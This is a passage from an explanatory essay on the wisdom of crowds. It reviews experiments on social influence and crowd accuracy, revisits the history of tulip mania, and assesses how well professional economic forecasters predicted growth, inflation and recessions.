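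A small gain is also hard to detect. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, individuals were right 75 percent of the time, the majority was right 86 percent of the time, and the surprisingly popular rule was almost always right in large crowds. But a study with 50 questions and 30 people would have found a statistically significant advantage over the majority only 40 percent of the time, so a single small test that finds no benefit is weak evidence against the rule. Betting markets, such as those on elections, also let a well-informed minority outweigh the majority, but they need an outcome that will settle the bets. The surprisingly popular rule doesn't, so it can be used on disputes about history or law.

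### Most hard questions do not have one tempting answer

Researchers chose the examples of football bets and Philadelphia because people tend to get them wrong. To see how common such questions are, Vercammen, Marcoci and Burgman (2021), in *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets*, gave reasoning problems to 95 online workers in Britain and the United States. Nine came from a published set that psychologists use to reveal common errors, such as ignoring sample size or expecting a run of luck to even out.

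The workers answered only 40 percent of these nine problems correctly on average. But the correct answer was still the most common one on six of them, because the wrong answers were scattered. Suppose a question has five options, and 30 percent of people choose the right one while the rest split evenly among the four wrong ones, at 17.5 percent each. The most common answer in a large enough crowd will almost certainly be right. If 50 percent had chosen the same wrong option, the most common answer in a large crowd would almost certainly be wrong.

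Vercammen and colleagues measured the effect of group size by drawing random groups of 1 to 25 workers, taking each group's most common answer, and repeating this 1,000 times for each size. Larger groups scored higher on the nine problems overall but lower on the three that had a popular wrong answer. On those three, accuracy fell faster with group size when the wrong answer was more popular. One of the three tested whether people take account of sample size, and another tested whether they can tell from statistics that two things are related.

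The workers also read eight syllogisms (short arguments with two premises and a conclusion) and judged whether each conclusion followed logically. An example is that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises, because things other than flowers also need water. In half the syllogisms, as in this one, people's beliefs about the conclusion conflicted with the logic.

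The workers were right 92 percent of the time when belief and logic agreed, but only 36 percent when the two conflicted. Many apparently judged whether the conclusion was believable, much as the football fans judged who would win. Most workers were wrong on each of the four conflicting syllogisms, and larger groups did worse on them. If every person had a 36 percent chance of being right on each one, the majority in a group of 25 would be right only about 8 percent of the time.

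The format of the questions probably contributed to this difference. The nine reasoning problems had several possible wrong answers, and people who misread a problem, lost interest or fell for an error often chose different ones. The syllogisms offered only two choices, valid and invalid, so all these mistakes led to the same wrong answer. The football bets and the Philadelphia question also had only two options. Offering more options can spread errors across different answers, but it would not help if most people still preferred the same wrong one.

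Vercammen and colleagues also found a way to choose better crowds. They gave the workers four short questions with an appealing wrong answer, similar to a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Among the 35 workers who got at least two of the four questions right, the majority was right on all four conflicting syllogisms, and larger groups did better instead of worse. Groups drawn from these workers reached perfect scores on six of the nine reasoning problems, while groups drawn from all the workers came close to perfect on three.

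The test took workers only a little over two minutes on average, but it excluded 60 of the 95. The researchers had designed the study to examine group size and added the screening analysis afterwards, so the size of the benefit is uncertain until someone repeats the study with new people. The test also selects for people who can resist a tempting answer by thinking longer. That ability helps with a syllogism, where everyone has the information they need, but someone who has never heard of Harrisburg can't work out that it is the capital of Pennsylvania by thinking longer.

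## The Zurich experiment: what happens when guessers see each other's answers

The football fans and the people who thought Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania each shared a mistake within their group without consulting one another. People can also come to share an error through social influence, which means changing their answers after seeing those of others. This breaks the independence that averaging relies on, but it does not necessarily make the average worse, and experiments have had conflicting results.

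### Six questions, five guesses each

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) describe the best-known of these experiments in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They recruited 144 students at ETH Zurich, in twelve sessions of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each of six factual questions about Switzerland five times. The researchers chose questions whose answers students would know roughly but not exactly. Each of the five guesses earned 1.40 Swiss francs if it was within 10 percent of the truth, and smaller amounts if it was within 20 or 40 percent, so students gained nothing by agreeing with the others.

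In the control condition, students saw only their own previous guess before guessing again. In the "aggregated information" condition, they also saw the arithmetic mean of the group's latest guesses. In the "full information" condition, they saw all twelve guesses and a chart of how each person's answers had changed. Every session used each condition for two of the six questions. The table shows the first guesses, which all 144 students made before seeing anyone else's.

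| Question | True value | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre in Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 (+1,337%) | 132 (−28%) |
| Length of the Swiss–Italian border, km | 734 | 1,959 (+167%) | 338 (−54%) |
| Zurich's gain in inhabitants, 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 (+166%) | 8,178 (−19%) |
| Registered murders, 2006 | 198 | 838 (+323%) | 174 (−12%) |
| Registered rapes, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 (+59%) | 285 (−55%) |
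| Registered assaults, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 (+1,357%) | 6,039 (−35%) |

The arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21 percent of cases. The geometric mean, compared on a logarithmic scale, was closer in 77 percent, so Lorenz and colleagues used it to measure the crowd's error. The geometric mean was too low on all six questions, which means the students already erred in the same direction before they influenced each other.

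### A narrower spread around the same error

Guesses moved much closer together in both information conditions and hardly at all in the control condition. The average did not get worse. The error of the geometric mean fell slightly, mostly when students saw the arithmetic mean, although the evidence for this improvement was mixed. Lorenz and colleagues think the improvement was a by-product of their design. The arithmetic mean was too high and the geometric mean too low, so showing students the arithmetic mean pulled their guesses up towards the truth. With other questions, it might pull guesses in the wrong direction.

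The typical student's guess improved more than the group's average did. By the diversity prediction theorem, if the variance of the guesses falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the members must on average be closer to the truth. Becker's doctoral dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), reports that a later reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this. The dissertation's model of influence predicts a modest improvement in the group's estimate, but Becker calculates that the experiment was too small to detect it.

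Social influence harmed anyone who has to judge the answer from the guesses alone. Lorenz and colleagues in effect counted how many of the twelve guesses fell on each side of the truth and took the smaller count as a score. The best possible score is 6, when the guesses split evenly around the truth, and the worst is 0, when they all fall on the same side. Social influence lowered the score by about one point compared with the control condition.

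When a biased crowd's guesses move closer together, fewer of them tend to fall on the far side of the truth. Suppose the logarithms of twelve guesses form a bell curve centred 0.5 below the truth, so that the typical guess is about 40 percent too low. If their standard deviation is 1, between three and four people will guess too high on average. If influence halves the standard deviation, only about two will. The centre of the guesses has not moved, but someone who treats their range as a margin of error is now more likely to miss the truth.

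The students also rated their certainty from 1 to 6 after their first and last guesses, and those who saw other people's guesses gained substantially more certainty than those who did not. Lorenz and colleagues call this a psychological trap, because the group's estimate had not improved. Some of the extra confidence was justified, though, since the average student had moved closer to the truth. But agreement among twelve people who have seen each other's answers does not amount to twelve separate confirmations.

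A few students also typed enormous numbers to see how far the group's mean would jump or to draw a steep line on the chart. Lorenz and colleagues called these four guesses "fun moves" and dropped them from their analysis. Orzel's readers made similar joke entries, but in Zurich the distorted mean could also influence the other students' next guesses.

The Zurich findings come from one group of students and six questions on which the crowd guessed low. The effects were weaker on easier questions and among more confident students. The findings show that a narrow spread of answers is poor evidence of accuracy when people have seen each other's answers, but not that this influence makes the average less accurate.

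### Who listens to whom

A larger experiment found that influence can improve the average. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, recruited 1,360 people online and had them estimate quantities such as the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. Most took part in networks of 40. After a first guess, they revised their answers twice, each time after seeing the average guess of the people they were connected to. In 13 networks everyone had the same number of connections, and in another 13 one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else. The other 320 people revised their guesses twice without seeing anybody else's.

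In the evenly connected networks, the standard deviation of the guesses fell by 43 percent, a sharp drop like the one in Zurich, but the estimates also improved. The average error fell by 23 percent for individuals, 12 percent for the group median and 10 percent for the group mean. People who revised alone improved by only 3 percent, and the averages of their guesses did not change significantly.

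The median improved because it moved towards the mean of the first guesses. A group converges on that mean if everyone keeps moving towards the guesses they see and nobody has extra influence. Moving towards the mean usually helps when a few people guess very high and the median is too low.

The mean improved because more accurate people moved less. Suppose the truth is 1,000 and two people guess 900 and 400, for a mean of 650. The better guesser gives her own guess a weight of 0.8 and moves to 800. The worse guesser gives his own a weight of 0.4 and moves to 700. Their new mean is 750, because the better guess had more influence. In the experiment, the correlation between a person's error and the size of their revision was 0.41. This was partly because inaccurate people tended to be further from their neighbours and so had more room to move. Controlling for that distance reduced the correlation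 to 0.25.

This last effect may not hold everywhere. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using the people who resist influence to improve a biased crowd's estimate, which can only work if those people tend to know more. But for the Princeton jar, people who kept their first guess were no more accurate than people who revised it.

The improvement was also modest. In the evenly connected groups, the mean guess was off by 0.69 standard deviations of the individual guesses at the start and 0.62 at the end. The mean of forty independent guesses with no shared error would typically be off by about 0.16. Most of the error was therefore common to the group, and exchanging numerical estimates removed little of it.

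In the networks with one central person, everyone else followed that person. The gap between the central person's first guess and the group's mean strongly predicted which way the mean would move, with a correlation of 0.92. The group's estimate improved if the central person's guess was on the same side of the mean as the truth and got worse if it was not, and the two outcomes were about equally likely. In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, a review of such work, Centola (2022) calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd.

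### Answering in turn

People often see earlier answers without anyone seeing theirs in return, as buyers do when they read reviews. *Is the true 'wisdom of the crowd' to copy successful individuals?* (King, Cheng and colleagues, 2012) tested this with the jar of 752 sweets, for which independent guesses had a median of 751. Other guessers received information about earlier guesses. Some kinds of information spoiled the result, but people did well when they learned the best guess so far. Their median was 795, which was 6 percent too high and less accurate than the independent median. King and colleagues nevertheless argue that copying successful people can make individuals and even small groups accurate.

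The organisers could announce the best guess so far only because they knew how many sweets were in the jar, and each announcement passed on some of that knowledge. When nobody knows the answer, people have to guess whose estimate is best, perhaps from past results on similar questions.

When a question has only two answers, an early mistake can spread to later answerers. Frey and van de Rijt tested this in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, using questions on subjects such as art, history and geometry in eight laboratory sessions. On the 25 questions that most people could answer correctly alone, independent groups reached a correct majority 179 times out of 200. Groups whose members saw earlier answers did so 160 times, so influence nearly doubled the number of failures, from 21 to 40. The thousand-question study by Simoiu and colleagues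 also found that showing people the consensus led to herding and worse crowd performance.

Frey and van de Rijt describe the process with a formula for the chance that the next person answers correctly:

1 / (1 + (d / (1 − d)) × e^(−s(2p − 1)))

Here d is the share of people who would be wrong on their own, p is the share of earlier answers that were right, and s is the strength of influence. If d is 0.4 and earlier answers are evenly divided, the next person has a 60 percent chance of being right whatever s is. With s at 3, the average value in the simulations, that chance drops to 36 percent if only one of the first three answers was right and rises to 80 percent if two were. Because each answer affects everyone who follows, the first few answers largely determine whether the group settles with more than 90 percent of people right or with about 19 percent right.

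The same randomness can help a group on questions that most people get wrong. A large independent crowd is then almost certain to choose the wrong answer, as Condorcet's calculation implies, but a crowd that sees earlier answers may happen to start with correct ones. Online groups of 100 reached the correct majority on such questions 9 percent of the time when people answered independently and 30 percent of the time when they saw earlier answers. The laboratory groups showed a similar but weaker pattern, and online groups of 15 showed none. Frey and van de Rijt had designed the experiments around easier questions, so few could test this.

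Researchers disagree about whether money makes people copy more. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* argues that rewards serving the individual do. In the online experiment by Frey and van de Rijt, however, earlier answers influenced people paid only for their own answers about a third less than people paid a mixture of individual and group rewards.

### When a dominant voice helps

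Almaatouq and colleagues proposed that these results conflict because the crowds started from different places. They model the group's final estimate as

ω × (one person's first guess) + (1 − ω) × (the mean of everyone's first guesses)

The parameter ω measures how centralised influence is. At 0, everyone counts equally, and at 1, one randomly placed person determines the estimate. In a large network where everyone is connected only to one central person, ω is about one third. The model calculates how often the centralised estimate is closer to the truth than the plain mean.

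Suppose nine people guess 400 and a tenth guesses 10,000. The plain mean is 1,360. With ω at one third, the estimate is 1,040 if one of the nine is at the centre and 4,240 if the tenth person is. Centralisation therefore brings the estimate closer to the truth nine times out of ten if the truth is 500, but never if it is 2,000.

The difference arises because most guesses in a long-tailed crowd are below the mean, so putting a random person at the centre usually lowers the estimate, which helps when the mean is too high and hurts when it is too low. In simulations with lognormal guesses, centralisation helped crowds that guessed too high or had widely scattered guesses, and it hurt crowds that guessed too low with little scatter.

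An earlier version of the work, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, gives a mathematical minimum for the chance that centralisation helps. For two families of long-tailed distributions (the Pareto and the log-Laplace), the minimum in a very large group depends on σ, the spread of the logarithms of the guesses:

| Spread σ | Minimum chance that the centralised estimate is closer |
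|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 |
| Exactly 1 | up to about 0.2, depending on the bias and on ω |
| Above 1 | 1 |

A minimum of 0 means only that the theorem gives no guarantee. When σ is above 1, the tail is so long that the plain mean keeps growing as more people join, because someone eventually guesses an absurdly large number. Almost any single person's guess is then more accurate than the mean.

For lognormal guesses, the minimum jumps from 0 to one half instead, and the threshold rises with group size. It equals the square root of half the natural logarithm of n, which is about 1.4 for 50 people and 1.9 for 1,000. The lines that Kao and colleagues fitted give a spread of 0.74 for the jar of 659 gumballs and 1.34 for the fullest jar, both below the threshold even for a group of 50. The casino guesses, with a spread of about 1.8, would pass the threshold for a group of that size.

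The measure makes centralisation look better than it is. In the example with a truth of 500, the centralised estimate is usually closer than the plain mean, but it misses by 3,740 when the tenth person is at the centre, and its average squared error is more than twice as large. In general, giving a random person extra weight adds variance without changing the expected value of the estimate, so the average squared error rises. With 50 people and ω at one third, the variance is 6.4 times that of the plain mean. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that the right measure depends on the application. Equal weights are still the better choice for someone who fears one huge miss.

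When a crowd's guesses have a long tail, a simpler remedy is to use the median. In the example, the median is 400 no matter who is at the centre, and it is closer to 500 than any of the other estimates.

Almaatouq and colleagues tested the model on the 54 tasks for which they had compared how well a lognormal curve and a bell curve fitted the first guesses. The tasks came from experiments with 2,885 people, including those of Lorenz and Becker. When the lognormal curve fitted better, groups that exchanged information had smaller errors than groups that did not, and when the bell curve fitted better, they had larger errors. The comparison of curves is useful because it requires only the first guesses, not the true answer.

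The reanalysis treated any exchange of information as more centralised than none, on the grounds that some people are always more persuasive or more stubborn than others. Its results are therefore better evidence about when interaction helps than about which network is best. The researchers also judged groups by their arithmetic mean, whereas Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean, which could account for part of the disagreement. When the Zurich students' guesses converged, the extreme ones came down, which can greatly improve an arithmetic mean of 838 murders while barely changing a geometric mean of 174.

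### Choosing which guesses people see

If seeing other people's guesses influences people, an organiser who knows which way a crowd errs could use that influence to correct it. Jayles and colleagues did this in the experiment where they used their slope of 0.9 to choose which guesses students saw. In groups of twelve, each student guessed a large quantity, saw between one and eleven of the other members' guesses, and then guessed again. The computer picked these guesses at random, by closeness to the group's median, or by closeness to a higher "shifted" value. The students did not know there were different methods.

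The researchers found the shifted value by dividing the logarithm of the group's median by 0.9, which corrects for the usual underestimate. For a median of 1,000, this gives about 2,150, and the students would see the guesses nearest to that number.

Individuals became more accurate with all three methods because their guesses moved closer together. The group's median improved most with the shifted guesses. It also improved slightly, by about the same amount, with the random and central guesses, partly because people give more weight to guesses above their own than to guesses below.

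The organiser has to know beforehand that the crowd will guess too low, by roughly how much, and that the new question resembles the old ones. These conditions are hard to meet. The formula for jars turns a median of 1,000 into 1,285, much less than the 2,150 given by the other correction, although both address the same tendency to underestimate. With the casino chips of 2015, the crowd's geometric mean was nearly twice the true number, so showing players the higher guesses would have made their estimates worse.

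An organiser who knows all this can also correct the median directly, without showing the guessers anything. That would move the estimate much further, because people only partly follow what they see. In *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups*, by Jayles, Kim and colleagues, a typical person gave about a third of the weight to other people's guesses. Somebody who starts at 1,000 and sees 2,150 would then move to about 1,300. Showing people selected guesses makes more sense when the aim is to leave the people themselves better informed.

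The same experiment tested how much accurate information a group needs. Without telling the participants, the researchers added virtual participants who always gave the true answer and made up between 0 and 80 percent of the sequence. As their share rose, people's second guesses clustered more closely around the truth. A model fitted to the data also predicted that a moderate amount of false information could help if the false values were too high, because they would offset people's tendency to guess low.

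Whether people see every guess or only a summary seems to matter less. In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) showed students either up to eleven guesses or their geometric mean. Accuracy improved by similar amounts in both cases, but students moved further towards the mean than towards a list of guesses. That larger shift fits the Zurich result, where the truth moved further towards the edge of the range of guesses when people saw the mean than when they saw every guess.

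### Small groups that talk

In these experiments people exchanged only numbers. In a conversation they can also give reasons and share relevant knowledge. But some people talk more or are more persuasive than others, so Almaatouq and colleagues treat open discussion as a form of centralised influence. They treat influence as fairly even in the Delphi method, in which a coordinator passes estimates between participants over several rounds.

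Early evidence in favour of discussion was hard to interpret. Becker describes a 1973 experiment in which groups gave better estimates after discussion than people working independently. However, the groups had several attempts and the independent people had only one, so the groups may simply have benefited from thinking again.

Joaquin Navajas and colleagues published a much larger test in 2018. At a live event in Buenos Aires, they asked 5,180 people general knowledge questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers, and finally answered alone again. The average of the agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all the first answers, even when it included only four groups.

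Averaging 5,180 separate guesses removes almost all the noise, so the 20 people in four groups could do better only if discussion had reduced the error that the whole crowd shared. The groups also did not hear one another, so a persuasive but mistaken person could mislead only the four others in their group.

### Tulips and other manias

The idea that influence can ruin a crowd's judgement is much older than these experiments. The Scottish journalist Charles Mackay wrote its most famous version in 1841, in the book now known as *Extraordinary Popular Delusions and the Madness of Crowds*. He wrote that people "go mad in herds, while they only recover their senses slowly". One of his examples was the Dutch trade in tulip bulbs in the 1630s. In his account, people of every class neglected their work to speculate in bulbs, and a single bulb could cost as much as a long list of goods, including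 livestock, grain, wine and furniture. He wrote that many people were left poor when prices collapsed in 1637, and that Dutch commerce took years to recover.

Later research contradicts much of this. The historian Anne Goldgar searched Dutch archives for her 2007 book *Tulipmania* and found that the buyers were mostly merchants and skilled craftsmen, not the whole population. She identified only 37 people who had spent more than 300 guilders on bulbs, about a year's wages for a master craftsman, and found no one bankrupted by the crash. Many of the stories Mackay repeated originated in pamphlets mocking the trade.

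The economist Peter Garber argued in 1989 that the high prices of rare bulbs were less strange than they look. A grower who owned a new variety could multiply it and sell the offspring, so the first bulbs were valuable and the price fell as supply grew. Prices for prized bulbs followed a similar course in the eighteenth century. Garber found it harder to explain why the prices of ordinary bulbs rose so steeply and then collapsed in early 1637, and this brief episode is the strongest evidence of a mania.

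Lorenz and colleagues compare their students, who saw each other's guesses, with traders, who see a stock's previous price, and they cite the financial crisis of their time as an example of the same mechanisms. Traders do influence one another, and a rising price can make a belief look better supported than it is. But a price isn't the mean or median of traders' opinions, so a price that turns out to be too high doesn't show that the average opinion was too high.

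Suppose ten people value a bulb at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 guilders respectively, and two bulbs are for sale. The two people with the highest estimates buy them at a price between 80 and 90, although the average estimate is 55. The person who thinks a bulb is worth 10 has no effect on the price unless they own one to sell or can bet on a fall. In the Boston coin auctions, the winning bids were also too high, although the average estimate was too low.

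Buyers also don't have to believe that a tulip bulb is worth what they pay for it. Someone who values a bulb at 50 guilders may sensibly pay 150 if she expects to sell it next week for 200. She is estimating what other buyers will do, and she may be right even when the price is absurd. A bulb also has no true value that an experimenter could reveal after the fifth guess, as Lorenz and colleagues could with the length of the Swiss–Italian border.

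## Economic forecasters and the recessions they missed

Forecasts of economic growth can eventually be checked against official figures. In the United States, the Survey of Professional Forecasters collects such forecasts from economists. *The Wisdom of a Kalman Crowd* (2019) describes it as the country's oldest quarterly survey of its kind. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started it in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia (the Philadelphia Fed) took it over in 1990.

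Every quarter the bank asks economists at banks, universities, consultancies and trade associations to forecast output, prices, unemployment and other indicators for the current quarter and each of the next four. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, report that about 40 economists have answered each survey since 1990 and that participants stay for 15 quarters on average. They answer without seeing one another's forecasts, so the survey itself does not expose them to the kind of influence that narrowed the guesses in Zurich, but their errors are still strongly correlated.

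### What averaging gains

In this survey, Reia and Fontanari found that the mean forecast was more accurate than most of the panel only about two times in three, while the mean of simulated unbiased forecasters almost always was. They treated each question as a separate round, with questions on ten indicators and about 37 forecasters per round. They drew the simulated answers from a bell curve centred on the true value, with the same spread as the real panel's answers.

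The real panels did worse because the truth often lay far to one side of their forecasts. If inflation turns out higher than anyone expected, every forecaster above the mean beats the mean and every forecaster below it does worse. Roughly half the panel is on each side, so the mean is about as likely as not to beat most members. A figure of two thirds is plausible for a mix of such rounds and rounds where the forecasts fell on both sides of the truth.

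The real mean also failed the standard-error test in 85 percent of rounds. Reia and Fontanari took this as evidence of bias, but the test can't distinguish a lasting bias from a surprise that all the forecasters missed in a single quarter. Diebold and colleagues estimated that the errors of two panel members correlate at 0.80 to 0.84 on average for growth and at 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. With a correlation of 0.8, the shared part of the error is typically twice as large as the spread of the forecasts, or about 12 standard errors for a panel of 37. Such a panel would fail the test in about 87 percent of rounds even if its errors averaged zero over the years.

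The table converts their estimates for forecasts one quarter ahead into typical errors, in percentage points at an annual rate. The data run from 1968 to 2023, and the collapse and rebound of output in 2020 probably made the growth errors larger.

| | One forecaster | Average of 5 | Average of 15 | Average of an endless panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 4.31 | 3.95 | 3.89 | 3.86 |
| Inflation | 1.91 | 1.56 | 1.49 | 1.46 |

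Forty growth forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones by the formula for dependent sources, and 40 inflation forecasters to about 1.7. Diebold and colleagues conclude that five to ten forecasters provide nearly all the benefit of averaging. They add that this result does not necessarily justify shrinking the survey, because it describes an average over all possible groups, and any particular group of five can do much better or worse.

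### Much ado about nothing?

Reia and Fontanari chose that title because they thought the crowd's moderate advantage over its members did not justify its reputation. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari repeated the exercise with 20 indicators and 15,455 rounds, and measured how far off the forecasts were as well as how they ranked. The mean and median forecasts were each off by about 20 percent on average, a randomly chosen forecaster by 22 percent, and the most accurate forecaster in each round by 15 percent. A standard statistical model that extrapolates from the previous 12 quarters was off by 31 percent.

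The small gap between 22 and 20 percent may be misleading, because a few rounds with enormous errors dominate these averages. In about 3 percent of rounds, the crowd's error was larger than the true value. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* gives each round equal weight by dividing every error by the average member's error in that round. Across about 28,000 six-month-ahead forecasts of six indicators, the error of the panel's mean was 21 percent smaller than the average member's.

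The winner's 15 percent is also unavailable to anyone choosing a forecast in advance, because the winner changes. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, whom the Wall Street Journal named the most accurate of its roughly 50 economists for the second half of 2005. For the first half of 2006, his growth forecast ranked 34th and his inflation forecast 32nd. Anyone who has the forecasts can always use their mean at no extra cost, and in two rounds out of three it will beat most of the panel.

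Reia and Fontanari are right that the panel's forecasts are much less accurate than the best-known stories about crowds suggest. The crowd was within 5 percent of the truth in 58 percent of rounds, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Some indicators, such as total output, rarely change by more than a few percent in a quarter, so repeating the last figure would often be as close. Still, the method reliably beats choosing an economist at random, so "nothing" is too strong.

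### What disagreement on the panel means

People often advise anyone assembling a crowd to make it diverse. Duke University professor Jack Soll gives the usual reason in the Fuqua School of Business's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* He says people with different information and training are more likely to guess on both sides of the truth, so their errors cancel. Some readers of the diversity prediction theorem go further and expect a crowd to be more accurate whenever its answers are more spread out.

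The economists' forecasts show the opposite pattern. Reia and Fontanari found that the panel's mean forecast of total output in current prices tended to have a larger error when the individual forecasts were more spread out. The correlation was 0.31 for the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for four quarters ahead.

The likely reason is that some quarters are harder to forecast than others. When the outlook is unclear, economists disagree more and miss by more. Forecasts for the current quarter were about one-fourth as spread out as forecasts for a year ahead, and about three times as accurate. Spread and error were correlated even among the simulated unbiased forecasters, at 0.37 to 0.44, because the standard error of their mean is proportional to their spread.

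The advice to seek diversity is about choosing between two panels for the same question, so these correlations don't refute it. The figures for growth and inflation are a better test, and they suggest that averaging helps more when forecasters' errors are less alike. Averaging an unlimited number of forecasters would remove about 42 percent of one forecaster's expected squared error for inflation, but only 20 percent for growth. Diebold and colleagues attribute the difference to methods. Simple models of growth are hard to beat, so forecasters agree more, while inflation is more complicated and warrants a wider range of models.

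It makes sense to recruit people who work in different ways and to treat wide disagreement among them as a sign that the question is hard. Soll and his colleagues found that people struggle to do both. They asked participants to imagine owning a company and gave them four consultants to predict its value. Participants who saw only the consultants' fields of expertise preferred a varied group. Those who saw only the predictions trusted consultants more when their answers were similar, even though varied groups naturally disagree more.

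### A smaller panel with a better record

Choosing forecasters by past accuracy can improve a panel slightly. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* ranked the economists in each round by their recent records and averaged only the forecasts of the best few.

| Forecast used | Error below that of the average member |
|---|---|
| Best member in the previous round | 15% |
| Best member over all earlier rounds | 10% |
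| Mean of the whole panel | 21% |
| Mean of the three best in the previous round | 25% |
| Mean of the six best over all earlier rounds | 25% |

Following the previous quarter's most accurate forecaster was worse than averaging everyone, but averaging the three most recent top forecasters was better. A small group excludes the weakest forecasters without depending on identifying the single best one. Soll describes a related analysis of the same survey in which the ten economists with the best records over the previous five quarters were more accurate than the whole panel. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a similar result with forecasts collected by the European Central Bank, using a measure of how much each person contributes to the group's accuracy.

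The gain over the full panel is small, about 5 percent of its error, and the best group size varies. In another set of forecasts, 11 economists predicted short-term interest rates in 24 rounds, and the mean of all 11 was off by 0.48 percentage points on average. Using only the two best forecasters from the previous round increased the error to 0.51, while using the best three reduced it to 0.47 and the best six to 0.46. Selection also can't remove an error that the best forecasters share with the rest.

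### 153 recessions

Recessions show how large that shared error can be. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) studied each country's mean forecast of annual growth from Consensus Economics' monthly surveys of private forecasters. Their data cover 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 and include 153 recessions, defined as years in which output fell.

| When the forecast was made | Recessions predicted (of 153) | False alarms (in 1,153 other years) | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
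|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

Forecasters predicted only five of the 153 recessions, or about one in 30, in April of the year before. None of the five was among the 70 recessions before the global downturn that began in 2008. Even in October of the recession year, forecasters expected growth in 35 cases. The International Monetary Fund did little better, missing 147 of the 153 in April of the year before.

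The recessions of 2011 and 2012 again came largely as a surprise, according to VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research. Researchers who used quarterly figures to define recessions more precisely found the same weakness in the forecasts. The American record is better only because it is judged by a lower standard. Morningstar's *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?* counts eight signals from the Philadelphia survey that corresponded to real recessions, but they usually came after the recession had begun.

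These figures aren't evidence that economists are habitually too optimistic, because anyone who looks only at recession years will find forecasts that were too high. Nash found low forecasts in boom years for the same reason, and so did An and colleagues, who defined a boom as a year in which growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. In December of such years, forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low.

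A single number is also a poor way to express the risk of a recession. Suppose an economist sees a 30 percent chance that output will fall by 2 percent and a 70 percent chance that it will grow by 3 percent. Her average expectation is growth of 1.5 percent. If she reports that figure and the recession comes, she counts among those who missed it, although she gave it a 30 percent chance. Since only 12 percent of the years in the data were recessions, sensible forecasters would rarely predict a fall in output a year ahead. Asking them for probabilities would reveal some of the risk that a single number leaves out.

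### Too hopeful, then too gloomy

Economists made two large errors in quick succession in the early 2020s, the first about inflation. In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2021 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2021), the median forecasts of 39 economists were that the PCE index, a measure of consumer prices, would rise by 2.0 percent over 2021 and 1.9 percent over 2022. By November, according to the *Fourth Quarter 2021 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2021), the panel had raised its forecast for 2021 to 4.9 percent but its forecast for 2022 to only 2.4 percent. Early in 2022 it raised the 2022 forecast to 3.1 percent, as MNI's *Forecasters Increase Inflation Views* reported. The index actually rose by 5.9 percent from the end of 2021 to the end of 2022, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

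The table shows how the surprises accumulated in the panel's forecasts of the consumer price index (CPI). For each quarter, it compares the panel's forecast from one survey earlier with its forecast once the quarter had begun. The second row, for example, comes from the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2021 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2021).

| Quarter | CPI forecast three months earlier | CPI forecast during the quarter |
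|---|---|---|
| January–March 2021 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| April–June 2021 | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| July–September 2021 | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| October–December 2021 | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| January–March 2022 | 3.0% | 5.5% |

Each time the forecasters raised their inflation forecasts, they still expected inflation to fall back soon. In November 2021 they forecast 4.6 percent for the current quarter, 3.0 percent for the next and 2.6 percent for the one after.

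A year later, economists expected a recession. The 38 forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) predicted that American output would grow by only 0.7 percent in 2023. On average, they saw a 47.2 percent chance that it would shrink in the first quarter, according to *The Most Widely Anticipated Recession Ever*, from the investors' newsletter Yardeni QuickTakes. Economists in a January 2023 Wall Street Journal survey, quoted by the blog EconomicGreenfield (2023), were more pessimistic. They thought a recession was unavoidable and expected output to shrink in the second quarter, stay flat in the third and grow at an annual rate of 0.6 percent in the fourth.

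The recession did not happen. BEA's *GDP and the Economy* (2024) reports growth of 2.5 percent in 2023, up from 1.9 percent in 2022. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter and 3.4 percent in the fourth. The Philadelphia panel's forecast for the year was 1.8 points too low. Its 47 percent estimate was not in itself a failed prediction, since an event with a 47 percent chance is more likely not to happen. The Wall Street Journal's economists, however, wrongly predicted a recession.

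The inflation forecast and the growth forecast were both too low, which made the first too optimistic and the second too pessimistic. A forecaster who concluded from 2021 and 2022 that economists underestimate bad news, and so made a gloomier forecast for 2023, would have increased the error.

### Why economists err together

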